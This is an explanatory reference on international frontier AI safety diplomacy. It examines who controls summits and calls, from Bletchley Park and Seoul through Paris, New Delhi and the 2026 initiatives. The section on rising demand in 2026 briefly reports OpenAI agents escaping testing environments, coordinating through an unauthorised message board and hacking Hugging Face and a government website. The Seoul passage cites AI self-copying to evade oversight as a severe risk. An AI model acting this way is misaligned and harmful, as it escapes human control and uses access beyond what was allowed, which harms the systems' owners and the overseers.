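# National leadership and multilateral ownership in frontier AI safety diplomacy

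## Who convenes talks on frontier AI safety, and what leading and owning them mean

Frontier AI safety diplomacy is the international negotiation over the risks of *frontier AI*, which means general-purpose or specialised systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. It covers how companies should test these systems, who should be told about accidents, and what governments should do when a system turns out to be dangerous. Governments have held summits on the subject since 2023, when Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park.

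The eleven weeks to early December 2026 brought five new texts or meetings on frontier AI safety. On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for the control of frontier models. Two days later France, which chaired the UN Security Council that month, convened a ministerial briefing there on the models' risks. On 9 November governments, researchers and AI companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. Barbados and the United Nations held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. On 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had signed ten principles. Negotiations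 on the principles had begun after King Charles III invited interested parties to Dumfries House in Scotland.

No standing international body has worldwide authority over frontier AI, and none of these meetings created one. At the close of the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called existing protections fragmented and asked member states to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had explained beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Støre and Stubb want something firmer, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Støre compared it to the International Atomic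 Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). That institution is still only a proposal. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a founding agreement, but no G7 or EU country was among its first 29 signatories (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*).

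### Why demand rose in 2026

The main reason is that AI systems broke into other people's computers. In July a swarm of autonomous OpenAI agents escaped the company's testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that the UN's scientific panel on AI described the episode just as the General Assembly was opening. CNA's *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy* reports that on 23 September, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking to the Security Council, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files. Støre gave alarm among people inside the AI companies as a further reason for his own initiative.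 When Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, asked Gill what lay behind the Bridgetown summit, Gill pointed to incidents of models hacking into websites. To show how far the concern had spread, he said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

Other counts differ. According to allAfrica's *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, put the 2026 figure at 128 delegations when he closed the debate, up from five four years earlier. A preliminary analysis reported in Anews's *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) found 122. For the 2023 debate, Quartz counted more than 20 speakers and Digital Watch counted 39, so totals can nearly double depending on the method or the day the count stops. The three counted for 2017 seem to include Secretary-General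 Guterres, who recalled in his 2023 speech, reproduced in the collection *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, that only two other leaders had used the term in 2017.

All of these figures show a steep rise in attention to AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean a wish for safety talks. Donald Trump also spoke about AI from the podium, to reject what he called a globalist scheme to control it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the UN consulted governments, companies, academics and campaigners ahead of its July dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Some of the 135 probably want access to AI more than limits on it.

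### Hosts, calls, presidencies and mandates

A *host*, or convenor, is the government that calls a meeting, pays for it and invites the participants. Switzerland is the next host in the AI summit series, which began at Bletchley Park. Its government announced that it had settled the financing a month before President Guy Parmelin told the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host the next one, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

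A *call* is a non-binding political text that sponsors can publish without a meeting and that other leaders or companies may sign later. One example is the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which appeared with 22 names and an invitation for leaders of other countries to add theirs.

The *presidency* of a group such as the G7 or G20 is the role of chair, which rotates among its members each year. The country that holds it gets an audience of governments that would have met anyway. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will use it to begin work on global AI standards, as UNN reported in *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026).

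A *mandate* is formal authority from member states for a body to do a stated task for a stated time. The UN General Assembly gave mandates to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's mandate lasts three years, while the Dialogue may meet only once more after its first session in July 2026.

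A *secretariat* is the standing staff that keeps records, prepares meetings and tracks promises from one meeting to the next. The UN has a large one, which Guterres heads until the end of 2026. The AI summit series has only an ad hoc arrangement, and Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, give this as one reason for its limited long-term effect on policy.

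An *AI safety or security institute* is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It made earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The table sets out the main convenings from 2023 to 2028. Where several governments shared the work it names the one that led.

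| Date | Lead convenor | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Britain | AI summit series (Bletchley Park) |
| 2024 | South Korea | AI summit series (Seoul) |
| February 2025 | France | AI summit series (Paris) |
| February 2026 | India | AI summit series (New Delhi) |
| 15–17 June 2026 | France | G7 summit (Évian) |
| 6–7 July 2026 | United Nations | Global Dialogue, first session (Geneva) |
| 16 July 2026 | China | Signing of WAICO's founding treaty (Shanghai) |
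| 21 September 2026 | Norway and Finland | Call |
| 23 September 2026 | France | UN Security Council briefing (New York) |
| 9 November 2026 | France | Meeting and call (Paris) |
| 23 November 2026 | Barbados and the United Nations | Special summit (Bridgetown) |
| December 2026 | King Charles III | Principles for companies (Dumfries House) |
| May 2027 | United Nations | Global Dialogue, second session (New York) |
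| June 2027 | Switzerland | AI summit series (Geneva) |
| December 2027 | Britain | G20 summit (Manchester) |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | AI summit series |

Half of the sixteen entries fall between June and December 2026. France accounts for four of the sixteen, acting as a host in its own right, as holder of the G7 presidency and as chair of the Security Council.

### Declarations, treaties and organisations

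The entries also differ in what they commit anyone to. A government that signs a non-binding declaration makes a political promise. It may face embarrassment if it departs from the text, but no court can enforce the declaration and its parliament need not approve it. Leaders can therefore sign one within days, and signing can commit a government to little. The Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the Norwegian and Finnish call includes no new agency, no technical threshold for intervention and no compulsory testing regime, leaving governments to negotiate these later.

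A treaty is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. After signing, each state usually has to ratify the treaty through its own procedures. The treaty enters into force once its conditions are met, often a minimum number of ratifications. This takes time, and a state that signs may never ratify.

An organisation with members normally starts from a treaty and adds organs that meet regularly, a budget, a staff, and rules for taking decisions and admitting new members. In this field, the example is WAICO, whose 29 founding signatories agreed to set up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa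 resta indietro* (2026).

Legal force and control are separate matters, so these forms cannot be ranked on a single scale from one country's initiative to common property. A treaty can found an organisation in which one state supplies the building, the staff and most of the money. The UN's Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone, but the General Assembly created it by vote and can extend it or let it lapse.

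### Six control questions

Under *national leadership*, one government, or a few, decides who attends, what they discuss and which text they consider. Under *multilateral ownership*, the participating states take those decisions under rules that they have agreed and can change. Official descriptions are a poor guide to which of the two is at work, since nearly every host describes its meeting as inclusive. Six questions do better. The yardstick is this reference's own:

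1. Who decides the invitations?
2. Who decides the agenda?
3. Who decides the text?
4. Who decides the money and staff?
5. Who decides the follow-up?
6. Who decides the next host?

Suppose a foreign minister hosts a dinner for ten governments to discuss AI risks. She and her staff are responsible for every part of it. They choose the guests and the subject, pay for the dinner from the ministry's budget, and write any summary released the next morning, quite possibly before the dinner starts. Nobody checks whether the guests keep their promises unless she follows up, and a second dinner takes place only if she or one of the guests decides to host it.

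Her guests have some power, since they can stay at home or refuse to put their names to the summary. The United States and China have a great deal, because a dinner without them can settle little about the frontier. The UN's scientific panel estimates that they hold roughly 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. But a refusal can only block, and it doesn't give the absent government a say in what the others discuss. The arrangement's one real merit is speed, since she can hold the dinner next week.

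The UN General Assembly is an example of an organisation whose members vote. Its 193 members attend by right, not by invitation. They settle the agenda among themselves and do much of the drafting in six main committees, where they all have seats. They also consider the budget and elect key officials, according to allAfrica's account of the autumn session. The staff answer to the organisation, and members can pass a resolution instructing the Secretary-General, whoever is in office, to report back in a year. There is little need to find a next host, because the Assembly's own rules provide for a session every September.

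Participants can own a process in this sense without having equal influence over it. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on a recommendation from the Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto. Ownership also doesn't guarantee results, and 193 governments may take a year to agree on a text that the minister's office could finish in an afternoon. The two cases differ in whether the other participants can use a rule to overturn the convenor's answer. Without such a rule, the host still makes the decision, however widely she consults.

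Most of the real meetings fall somewhere between the dinner and the Assembly. G7 members host in rotation, so none can keep the chair or lose its turn, but each host has wide latitude over its own year. In June 2026 France brought AI executives to lunch with the leaders at Évian, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented, and involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the talks. The Bridgetown meeting resembled the Assembly in having the UN as co-host and about 150 expected participants, but its text was closer to what the dinner would produce. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome, and the closing text was the hosts' own appeal, without firm financial pledges, as Berliner Zeitung reported in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The follow-up may differ, because the hosts asked the UN's member states to take it over, but those states have yet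 to answer.

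## What a host government decides: Bletchley Park and Seoul

The summit at Bletchley Park was much more like a dinner hosted by a foreign minister than a session of the UN General Assembly. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced it in June 2023, days after hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" (ITPro Today, 2023). Over the next five months, British officials chose the subject, drew up the guest list and settled a text with the other governments. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, and the European Union took part on 1 and 2 November.

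### The subject and the guests

Officials narrowed the subject to two kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, such as using an AI system to mount a biological or cyber-attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to existing talks at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, so as not to duplicate that work.

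The timetable gave other governments little chance to object. Britain published five objectives on 4 September, as the prime minister's two representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, were starting talks with other countries. It also wrote the background reading, including a discussion paper on the risks published a week before the summit. Guests could still raise other matters at the summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some suggested that wider social harms might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights, and participants disagreed about which risks should come first. Participants also raised military use, though never as a main subject.

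The UK planned to host around 100 people at Bletchley Park, from a few countries and organisations that had already thought about the problem. About 150 came. The 28 countries represented were roughly a seventh of the UN's membership. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American (Brazil and Chile). Norway, Finland and Barbados, which all led their own initiatives in 2026, were not among the 28.

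The political row before the summit was over Sunak's invitation to China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, urged him to reconsider it and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, had reported disagreement among its contributors about the invitation. It raised practical concerns that China's presence might put off other participants, make discord more likely and discourage frank talk on some topics.

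Sunak's government invited China to only part of the summit. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, said China would not attend some sessions, where Britain preferred to work with "like-minded" countries, Dao Insights reported. A host can therefore decide who attends each session.

Britain had its own reasons for wanting China at the summit. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), written days beforehand for the London think tank Chatham House, predicted that several G7 leaders would stay away and argued that Chinese participation would help Britain assert its role. China gained a platform, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, used the opening session to defend the open release of AI models. He also said that all nations have the right to develop AI. One analyst told Henshall that this alluded to American restrictions on chip exports, which Washington had tightened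 two weeks earlier.

### The text and what it left out

The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* cites a government insider who told the Financial Times that the organisers wanted four results: a shared communiqué on the risks, an AI safety institute, an international research panel and the name of the next host. Britain more or less got all four, though the panel took the form of a scientific report with an international advisory group.

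The communiqué became the Bletchley Declaration. Governments agreed to it on the first day, which suggests that the autumn's talks had already settled most of the wording. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it the signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They then took on four tasks:

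- to identify the risks they share and build a scientific understanding of them;
- to develop risk-based policies in their own countries, including tools for safety testing and more expertise in government;
- to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- to keep a global dialogue going, and to meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration assigned developers of the most powerful AI systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to handle dangerous capabilities.

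The Declaration leaves out a great deal. No government promised to test a particular model, report an accident or pass a law. The text sets no danger threshold, budget or staff, and provides no way to check whether promises are kept. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times between them, and the signatories twice allowed for differing "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* that the Declaration explains little about how later summits would reach its goals. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* more harshly called it "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". That criticism is fair to the promises but less fair to the Declaration's account of the risks, since Sunak could tell the summit that both the United States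 and China had signed the first international statement on these risks (the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023)).

Some accounts credit the Declaration with more than it contains. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. The closest match is a separate statement from the second day at Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which ten countries and the EU, meeting with AI companies, planned to build up public testing capacity and share results where they safely could. That statement does not list China, India or 16 other countries that were at the summit. Ministers nonetheless told Parliament that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed to measures that included testing, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety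 Summit* (2023).

Britain could issue the chair's summary without anyone else signing it. Participants had discussed bolder ideas, such as putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, requiring proof of safety before release, and letting governments test models during training. British officials recorded these as matters for later summits. They also added some priorities that Britain held "beyond its role as Chair".

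### Leaders and national announcements

Some leaders seem to have sent deputies to Bletchley. The testing statement refers to "world leaders", but British officials' summary describes the same gathering as "world leaders and their deputies". Attendance matters to the host because senior guests give its text more weight, and because it wants an audience for its own national news.

Sunak used the Bletchley summit to announce Britain's AI Safety Institute. His press office said it would "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety" (the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*), while the testing statement presents it as Britain's contribution to a joint effort. Both descriptions can be true. Guests can also use a summit to promote their own national leadership, and the United States announced its own institute around the summit. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak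 Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that Washington didn't want to cede much of a leadership role to its close ally.

### Sharing the chair with South Korea

Before the delegates left Bletchley, Britain had arranged for South Korea to co-host what ministers called a "mini virtual Summit" within six months, and for France to hold the next full meeting. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day.

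CSIS reports that the co-hosts largely followed Britain's guest list and again kept China out of the leaders' session. The agenda changed more. Yoon announced that the discussion would expand to innovation and inclusivity, which for the governments included better access to AI for small firms and developing countries. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted the one thing that had made Bletchley distinctive.

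The safety sections don't support the complaint. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects three government texts that are in places much more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers said that AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. Leaders backed cooperation between safety institutes, and AI companies made their own safety commitments.

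Fewer governments endorsed these texts than the Bletchley Declaration. Ten countries and the EU, the same group as in the 2023 testing statement, adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on AI safety science. The other 18 countries from Bletchley signed neither, and China, at least, did not sign because it was not invited to the meeting that adopted them. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined the Bletchley signatories, but Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out. China's absence matters most because its representatives attended the ministers' meeting, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms. Beijing may have disliked the more detailed text or the direction of its relations with Washington, but the signatures alone don't establish which.

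Co-hosting also brought some modest follow-up. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) planned for a limited number of participants to tell the leaders how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. Including these reports was up to the co-hosts, one of which had run Bletchley, and no rule required later hosts to do the same.

### Why governments want to host

The most obvious motive for hosting a summit is influence over its agenda, and the two summits show how quickly that influence takes effect. Britain focused its meeting on misuse and loss of control. Six months later, South Korea put innovation and inclusivity in the title of the leaders' session.

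Prestige is almost as visible. British ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, took the effort as a sign that Sunak was thinking partly about his legacy.

There is less evidence that hosting attracted investment. Chatham House linked the summit to Britain's ambition to become a technology "superpower", and ministers used their report on it to promote £100 million for AI in the life sciences and £118 million for skills. But this was government spending, so it is weak evidence that the summit attracted private capital.

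Hosting can also protect a country's own rules. Sunak said beforehand that Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*. The Declaration then asked countries to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Britain had already used the term "pro-innovation" in the title of its March 2023 policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Other governments presumably liked the phrase too, since they kept it, but a host that helps write the common text is unlikely to end up with one that condemns its domestic policy.

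### What kind of leader Britain was

In his 1991 work on how states build international institutions, the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three forms of leadership. A structural leader turns power, such as wealth or control of a market, into bargaining leverage. An entrepreneurial leader frames the issues, finds formulas others can accept and brokers the deal. An intellectual leader supplies ideas that change how the negotiators understand the problem.

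Britain's strength was in brokering agreement. By inviting China to only part of the summit, Sunak got both great powers to sign the Declaration while keeping the talks on testing separate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that Britain had been well placed to serve as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

Britain also led intellectually, though it borrowed some of the ideas. British officials acknowledged that their definition of frontier AI drew on ones that companies and civil society already used. But Carnegie calls Britain's safety institute the blueprint for a growing network of institutes in other countries.

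Britain lacked structural leadership. Of the ten companies listed in the testing statement, all but France's Mistral were American or American-owned. Sunak could point to his government's privileged access to some of their models, but that access depended on the companies' trust, and they could presumably withdraw it. Britain's domestic rules were also unfinished, and the Institute for Government asked whether a country that had not fully worked out its own position could lead the development of a global one. These weaknesses probably help explain why Britain came away with signatures but few obligations. Sunak was also in no hurry to regulate at home, so he had little reason to press for binding rules abroad.

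### Speed, attention and exclusion

Velasco and colleagues make the best case for letting a host decide. Their January 2025 memo credits the early summits with filling a gap left by broader forums, engaging heads of state and pushing companies to act, all without a formal structure. They concede that this relied on hosts who could organise quickly and knew the subject, and that later hosts might not know it as well. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, which probably made its assessment of the summits more favourable.

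Critics argue that host governments serve their own interests and exclude most of the world. A writer for Media@LSE accused Sunak of excluding key actors, and pointed out that China had just launched a governance initiative that encouraged developing countries to join. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", partly because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms already happening. Most of the talks took place in private, according to UKTN (2023).

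The defenders are right about speed. Britain needed five months and the co-hosts about six, and each meeting produced agreed texts. The claim about leaders' attention is weaker, given the absences expected at Bletchley and that leaders at Seoul met only online. CSIS found that attendance fell in 2024, as one might expect of a "mini summit". The narrow subject lasted for only one meeting. A focus that depends on the host's preference is secure only until another government becomes co-host.

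The critics are right about exclusion, since 165 UN members were not represented at Bletchley. Their charge of self-interest is harder to judge, because Britain's institute brought the government prestige but also gave other countries a model to copy. It is also unclear whether a wider meeting would have agreed on more. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, is the vaguest of the main texts on safety, and the detailed passages were agreed at Seoul without China. Two summits are too few to show that including China made the text vaguer, but a host may well have to choose between a broad list of signatories and a precise text.

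The six control questions give these answers:

| Who decides? | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Britain, with different lists for different sessions | South Korea and Britain, largely following Britain's 2023 list |
| Agenda | Britain | The co-hosts, with South Korea widening it |
| Text | Britain led the negotiations on the Declaration; others could refuse to sign; Britain alone issued the chair's summary | The co-hosts led; others could refuse, and China stayed out of the ministers' text |
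| Money and staff | Britain | The co-hosts |
| Follow-up | Britain undertook to carry the conclusions forward; each government answered for its own promises | Each government for itself, with the French summit as the next checkpoint |
| Next host | Britain, by arrangement with South Korea and France | Nobody at Seoul, as France already had the place |

Co-hosting put two governments in charge instead of one. The other participants gained no vote and no rule they could invoke against the hosts. South Korea had influence over the agenda, but it had to hand over to a successor that Britain had announced six months earlier.

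## What changes when the host changes: Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France took over from South Korea as host of the next summit, with no instructions about what it should cover, and called it the AI Action Summit. India followed with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and Switzerland has chosen the name Geneva AI Summit for its meeting in June 2027. Only Britain put the word "safety" in its summit's title, and the subject became less prominent as later hosts left the word out.

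| Summit | Kept | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | A joint text for governments to sign | Frontier risk as the main subject | Jobs, culture, energy use and AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The wide agenda; voluntary promises by companies | Invitation-only attendance | Access to computing power, AI in local languages, national control over AI |
| Geneva, June 2027 (as planned) | Innovation as a leading theme; a joint declaration | The leaders' meeting | A declaration for the next host to develop |

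### Paris widens the agenda

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and co-chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. French officials had divided the preparations into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The dangers that had been the focus of the Bletchley Park summit now fell under trust in AI. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), puts attendance at more than 1,000 people.

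France had a reasonable case for a broad agenda, because a theme on work partly answered the trade unions that had criticised Bletchley's focus on future risks. France also had its own interests, and Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. That is better evidence that hosting attracts capital than anything Britain could show, although investors had probably planned some of it anyway.

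France also included people from outside government in the preparations, through a steering committee and working groups. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judge that these groups varied in their impact, and add that France restricted access to the main summit.

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the joint Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. They promised to narrow digital divides, avoid concentration in the AI market, prepare for changes in work and limit AI's environmental cost. On safety, they commended the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul but only "noted" the resulting voluntary commitments. "Noted" is one of the weakest verbs in diplomacy because it does not imply approval. They also offered further work on transparency and on the risks AI poses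 to reliable information. The statement does not mention loss of control or biological weapons.

The French had evidence on these dangers and, as hosts, decided how much to do with it. An international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had published its first full report on AI safety the month before. Britain had commissioned the report at Bletchley, partly to inform the later summits.

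### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

The two governments gave opposing reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The speech is the fullest public statement of Washington's reasons, though Vance did not go through the declaration's clauses. He spoke three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and Alanoca and Okolo describe the whole meeting as influenced by deregulation and hostility to talk of safety.

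Britain objected that the text did too little. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of it but found that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits the stated reason and a wish to stay close to the new American administration about equally well.

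France therefore had no easy compromise. More detail on governance and security might have won over the British but would surely have put off the Americans further. As host, France could choose the themes and lead the drafting, but it still could not get the signatures of Britain, which had founded the summit series, or the United States, where most of the frontier companies are based.

Refusing to sign had few consequences for the two countries. The series has no membership for a government to lose, and no rule required them to explain their refusal at the next meeting. The United States signed the next declaration a year later.

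### New Delhi puts access first

India was the first host from the Global South, loosely the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its government wanted AI diplomacy to address what those countries lack, such as computing power, data, and models that work in their languages. It also wanted more say for "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China with enough influence to act together. Alanoca and Okolo link this language to a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave at Davos a few weeks earlier. The other slogan was "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI systems it depends on.

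More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Hickok and colleagues. That is about one and a half times as many as in Paris and more than three times as many as at Bletchley. The signatories backed wider access to AI resources, innovation suited to local needs, and resilient national AI industries. Hickok and colleagues regret that the text neglects human rights and has no mechanism for tracking its voluntary commitments.

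Those gaps probably helped attract more signatories, since a government that dislikes international oversight could find little of it in the text. The vocabulary may have helped too. Hickok and colleagues point out that the White House and American AI companies increasingly use the words "democracy" and "sovereignty" to sell their products as an alternative to Chinese ones. An Indian official could read "sovereignty" as a reason to build models at home, while an American official could read it as a reason to buy American chips. Hickok and colleagues worry that poorer countries will end up renting models from large foreign companies.

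Indian and foreign AI developers also made two voluntary commitments: to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, and to test those systems in more languages and cultural settings. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include several of the largest AI companies, welcomed the attention to usage data and languages in *Building Momentum*, a post published the week after the summit. It said the data commitment matched recommendations from its own research. Both commitments could be useful, particularly to governments that want to know how AI is affecting employment, but neither deals with what a frontier model might do if its developer loses control of it.

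### Who got into the room

Attendance figures for the New Delhi and Paris summits are not directly comparable. India recorded 600,000 participants and Paris about 1,000, but India opened its summit to the general public and held a large exhibition alongside it. Changes in the preparations are better evidence of how access changed. The Indian government set up working groups, published their results, accredited events run by outside organisations and placed some civil society sessions on the official programme.

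The organisers kept civil society out when Modi addressed heads of state and company executives on the fourth day. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, praised the end of invitation-only attendance but called this exclusion a paradox. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled in a distant room as the last session of the last day. She also noted that the summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

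Although their organisations held a side event in New Delhi with more than 400 participants, Hickok and colleagues found that the discussions among academics and civil society had almost no connection to the decisions. In their view, India set the terms of participation itself instead of negotiating them with the participants. A foreign government might make the same objection to a summit host. Their criticism suggests that a host can admit many more people without giving up any control.

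### Development or frontier risk

India was asking for what most governments seem to want, judging by their answers to the UN's consultation before its July dialogue. The Bletchley agenda reflected the worries of countries that build advanced AI or expect to. Most countries do neither. They face the more immediate prospect of depending on foreign companies for systems that work badly in their languages, with no say in the price. Partnership on AI argues that infrastructure largely determines whether a country can take part as a partner or only as a recipient.

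A government with no AI industry has little reason to send a minister to a meeting about testing other countries' models. If the meeting also offers help with computing power, the minister may come, and may listen to the session on safety.

The counterargument is that the summits were the only high-level forum devoted to frontier risks, and no longer are. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as continuing what Paris began, "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation" and the promotion of national companies. They want more attention to solidarity and social impact, which they say no summit has made central, and do not argue for a return to Bletchley. But they also noticed that people working on AI ethics and safety gathered at events outside the main programme, such as AI Safety Connect.

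"Only forum" slightly overstates the loss, because government testing institutes kept working together at a technical level and the series had concentrated on frontier risk for just one full meeting and part of another. But no other regular gathering put the subject before heads of government. Five months after New Delhi, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and governments had no agreed procedure for warning one another about such an incident. In the autumn, Norway, Finland, France and Barbados all started or hosted something new, though they could have pressed for a place on the agenda in Geneva. France convened a separate meeting in November even though it had run a summit in the series.

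On balance, the reply is stronger. The UN had already set up its Global Dialogue, where countries could discuss development, and the first session in July 2026 drew people from more than 170 countries. There was no equivalent forum for frontier risk. India was entitled to correct a real neglect, but it could have done so and still kept a separate session on the most capable models, although the summit series did not require one.

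### What happened to the promises

Hickok and colleagues report that no framework exists for tracking a summit's promises after the next host takes over. Three cases from Bletchley and Seoul show why this matters.

Ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose danger thresholds in time for the French summit. The Paris statement contains none and does not explain what became of the plan. France, as host, had not promised to deliver them, and the ministers had put nobody in charge of the work. In October 2026, more than two years after Seoul, members of the Swiss parliament were asking their government to seek minimum standards based on what models can do, which is much the same task.

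AI companies did better, at least at publishing documents. Sixteen of them promised at Seoul that, before the Paris summit, they would publish their policies for handling severe risks. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and a few of these had not been among the original sixteen. A private body did this check, rather than the next host. Counting policies also can't establish that a company follows its own when a competitor is about to release a better model.

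The scientific report is the clearest success. Bengio's group delivered an interim version for Seoul and full editions before Paris and New Delhi. The group had a chair, a staff and funding from a government, so its work could continue through three changes of host. The work on thresholds had no chair, staff or government funding. A promise seems to last when someone is responsible for carrying it out between summits, although three cases are hardly enough to establish a rule.

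After New Delhi, Partnership on AI announced that it would do some of the missing work by tracking what governments and companies agreed at each summit, past and future, and how far they had got. It also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and intended to discuss progress at two UN meetings in Geneva that summer. It had already followed one subject from one summit to the next. After Paris, it began a year-long project on AI assurance, meaning independent checks that a system works as its developer claims, and it released the report in New Delhi.

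So far, Partnership on AI has only promised to track the commitments. The announcement gives no date for a first assessment and no method for deciding whether someone has kept a vague commitment. Many of the governments' pledges have no deadline or measurable result, so there may be little to track, and Partnership on AI has no authority to demand an answer from any government. Its ties to AI companies could make it better informed, but they are also a reason to want a second opinion when it assesses those companies.

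### Geneva's plan for continuity

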